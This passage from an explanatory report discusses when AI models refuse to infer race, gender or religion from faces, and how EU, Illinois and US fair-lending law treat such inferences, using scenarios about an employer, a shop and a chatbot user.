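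When a model refuses to label perceived gender or race, more useful information is lost, because models can often label these traits accurately enough for group totals, at least after correction. If refusals are more common for some groups or some users, they also distort an auditor's sample. An auditor can switch to an open model that answers everything, but so can someone who wants to profile strangers. In the editing experiment, the open model Qwen carried out every request.

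Blanket refusals still make casual misuse harder, since many people will use whatever assistant is on their phone and stop when it refuses. The Be My Eyes arrangement keeps the refusals for most users but allows descriptions in a product built for people who need them. A developer could give auditors similar access to labels for perceived attributes if they publish only group totals and delete the individual labels. The model could continue to refuse questions from both auditors and blind users about faith, sexuality and character, which can't be determined from a face.

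## What the law allows

Companies choose which requests their models refuse. European Union law bans some inferences from faces regardless of company policy. The United States has no equivalent federal ban, but some states restrict the collection of face data, and federal law restricts the use of race in lending.

### The EU ban

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political views, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban applies both to companies that sell such systems and to organisations that use them.

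The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and describes enforcement as highly fragmented. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of this ban, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

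The ban covers only inferences based on biometric data, meaning data derived by a technical process from someone's body or behaviour, such as a facial image. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data count as biometric only if they can identify a particular person. The AI Act has no such condition, so the ban can apply to a system even if nobody could identify the people it sorts.

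According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a system that claims to deduce religion from faces or tattoos is illegal. The guidelines do not count sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as a headscarf or a cross, as biometric categorisation, and they distinguish sorting people by skin colour from inferring their race. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

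These distinctions are hard to apply to a vision-language model. CLIP compares a sentence with the whole picture, so it might assign the label "Muslim" because of a headscarf, a face or both. The Commission doesn't explain how much the face has to contribute before the ban applies. A photo of a bedroom with nobody in it is an easier case, because inferring the owner's religion from a poster uses no biometric data.

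### Race, ethnic origin, age and gender

Some biometric categorisation is legal but "high-risk", so developers and users have extra duties, such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which attributes fall into this class. The table combines these guidelines with the ban and the GDPR's list of specially protected data.

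| Attribute inferred from a face | Banned by Article 5(1)(g) | High-risk as biometric categorisation (draft) | Specially protected by the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Ban applies instead | Yes |
| Religion, politics, sexual orientation | Yes | Ban applies instead | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Age, gender | No | No | No |

A system that infers age or gender can still be high-risk for another reason, for example if border officials use it to assess the risk a traveller poses.

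The difference between race and ethnic origin matters a great deal, but the Act defines neither. A category such as FairFace's "Latino" could count as either. A company could argue that its labeller infers ethnic origin and is therefore only high-risk, while a regulator could reply that the same labels describe race. The Commission's draft treats an airport system that sorts passengers by ethnic origin as high-risk, which supports the company's argument, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish ethnic origin from race.

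The high-risk duties for biometric systems don't apply yet. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The exception for labelling datasets

The ban doesn't cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". The European Commission explains that developers may need such labels to check that a dataset represents all groups equally, because a model trained on skewed data may discriminate. The Act may require this labelling for high-risk systems.

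The scope of the exception is less clear. The Act's introductory text gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests that the exception covers only visible features. The Commission reads it more broadly and accepts that labelling by "some protected sensitive information" may be necessary to prevent discrimination. On that reading, a developer can label the perceived race of people in a set of photographs, although labelling people this way as they walk past a camera would be illegal.

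The photographs must also be lawfully acquired. A developer who copied them from the web in breach of privacy law would probably lose the exception, even if the purpose was to make a model fairer.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. Anyone who handles personal data in the EU needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds. Article 9 of the GDPR also forbids most uses of "special categories" of data, including data that reveal race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception.

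The Court of Justice of the European Union considered indirect evidence of these traits in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including information about the person's spouse or partner. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the Court ruled that publishing a partner's name was processing sensitive data, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself, because readers could work out the person's sexual orientation from it.

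When a model labels an identifiable person "Black" or "Christian", the trait is explicit, so Article 9 applies even more clearly. Wrong labels are also covered, because the Court held in a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21) that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

It is harder to say whether an unlabelled photograph is already sensitive data, since anyone looking at it can form an impression of the person's race. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the 2022 judgment as a very broad reading of the GDPR, which taken literally could cover nearly every portrait. But according to the GDPR's introductory text, photographs should not always be treated as sensitive data. A cautious company would assume that Article 9 applies no later than when it asks a model to infer a sensitive attribute from the photograph.

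### Permission to look for bias

Article 9 creates a problem for auditors, who need sensitive data to find out whether a system discriminates. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The permission now also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that only use an AI system. It applies even though the high-risk duties have been postponed, and it doesn't require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

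An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to meet several conditions:

- The work must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough.
- The organisation must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, and control who can see them.
- No other party may receive or access them.
- The organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
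- Its records must explain why it needed them.

For systems outside the high-risk class, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, summarised by the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test, and the final text keeps it. The new regulation doesn't amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025.

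Article 4a covers only bias in AI systems, so it excludes some of the audits that machine labels suit best. For example, the home-rental site described earlier was measuring its hosts' behaviour. It would need another exception to Article 9 unless an AI system also played a part in the hosts' decisions.

### Illinois and face scans

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the collection of biometric data and doesn't single out particular inferences. A private company must get a person's written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. Photographs themselves, demographic data and physical descriptions such as hair colour don't count as biometric data. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, without proving any further harm. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans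 by the same method, but a company that negligently scanned 10,000 people could still owe $10 million.

The best-known case involved identification. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a labeller that only assigns groups. CLIP turns the whole picture into an embedding, and a defendant could argue that this isn't a scan of face geometry. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover numerical face signatures that can't identify anyone. But a model's embeddings may identify people even if nobody designed them to, as the brain-scan experiments showed. Illinois courts also don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

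The Act exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, so a bank that inferred race from customers' photographs would probably not need written releases under it.

### Fair lending after the 2026 rule

Under its July 2026 rule, the CFPB no longer enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through disparate impact, the theory it used in the Ally case, which holds that a neutral policy can be discriminatory because of its effects. It is still illegal to discriminate intentionally or to choose a neutral-looking criterion, such as a neighbourhood, as a stand-in for race.

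The change removes one of the main reasons to estimate people's race, but it doesn't make doing so illegal. Mortgage lenders still have another reason, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB can't overturn that ruling by changing its own regulation. State laws may also allow such claims.

Some of the correction methods described earlier give each group its own score cut-off. A US lender that used one of them to close a gap would be treating applicants differently because of their estimated race, which remains illegal. Changing a criterion for every applicant is safer.

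### A firm labels its own test images

Suppose the company with the face-recognition door is in the EU and uses a vision-language model to label its employees' photographs so that it can check whether the door fails more often for some groups.

Gender is the simpler attribute legally, because the AI Act doesn't restrict gender labels and the GDPR doesn't list gender as sensitive data. The company still needs an ordinary legal ground to use the photographs this way.

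For perceived race, the company needs both the labelling exception and Article 4a. The Commission's broad reading of the exception suggests that the labelling is allowed if the company acquired the photographs lawfully. The draft guidelines don't class this kind of access control as high-risk, so the company couldn't have relied on the old Article 10(5), but it can rely on Article 4a if it meets the conditions.

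Article 4a's ban on access by other parties could affect a company's choice of labeller. If the company sends the photographs to a commercial chat model, the model's developer receives them and produces the sensitive labels. The company could argue that a contractor working on its instructions isn't another party, but Article 4a doesn't define the term. Running an open model on the company's own computers avoids the question. The ban could also make it difficult to give the labels to an independent auditor.

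A regulator might also ask whether guessing employees' race is strictly necessary when the company could invite them to state it. Their answers would be sensitive data too, but more accurate, and employees would know the company had them. The company's case is even weaker if the labeller makes too many mistakes for the company to measure the gap.

The AI Act doesn't apply to testing a system before its release unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, which gives developers a further defence. The GDPR applies both before and after release.

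### A shop categorises its visitors

A shop may want to use a camera at its entrance to choose advertisements by visitors' age and gender. The European Commission gives this kind of advertising display as an example of biometric categorisation, but the ban doesn't cover age or gender. The Commission's draft also treats a system that guesses customers' gender for personalised advertising as outside the high-risk class. The shop would still need a legal ground under the GDPR.

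Inferring visitors' race from their faces is banned. Keeping only daily totals probably wouldn't avoid the ban, because the system has to categorise each visitor before counting them. The Commission lists software that counts people by age, gender and ethnicity as an example of individual categorisation, although the ban applies only if its other conditions are also met. The ban wouldn't cover a method that described a whole crowd without examining individuals.

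The shop might record its visitors, label the footage that evening and call the result a dataset. The exception's wording doesn't expressly exclude this, but its purpose is to improve datasets. A shop that used the labels to decide which products to promote would struggle to show that it was improving a dataset.

The two laws apply differently when a shop counts headscarves to estimate how many of its customers are Muslim. The AI Act's ban doesn't apply because the system looks at clothing. But if the shop can identify the customers, it is inferring their religion, so the GDPR's rules on sensitive data apply.

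Few shops in Illinois could collect a written release from everyone who walked in, so the legality of such a system there would depend on whether labelling people without identifying them counts as scanning face geometry. That question is unsettled.

### A user asks a chatbot about a stranger

If someone uploads a stranger's portrait to a chatbot and asks, out of curiosity, whether the person is gay, the AI Act's duties for users don't apply, because they exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. The GDPR has a similar exemption for private life, but the user could lose it by publishing the answer online.

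The exemption depends on why the person is asking. A recruiter who asks the same question about a job applicant is acting in a professional capacity and would break the ban. According to the European Commission, freelancers and journalists also count as professional users, and criminal activity is never purely personal. A stalker therefore can't rely on the exemption if the stalking is a crime.

The chatbot's developer remains subject to the Act in every case, but its duties are less clear because the Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose, and a general chatbot has many purposes. The Commission nevertheless expects developers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to be used in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards where feasible. It also accepts that for bans tied to a specific purpose, including this one, a developer may have to rely mainly on its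 instructions and terms of use. A refusal like GPT-4V's is therefore a sensible precaution, but the Commission's guidelines do not require one.

The ban's list of attributes doesn't include income, honesty or intelligence. The ban also doesn't apply when the picture shows a room or a street instead of a person. For example, a chatbot that infers a stranger's home town from a kitchen cupboard isn't performing biometric categorisation. If the stranger is identifiable, the GDPR can still apply to the company that runs the chatbot, even when the user is exempt.
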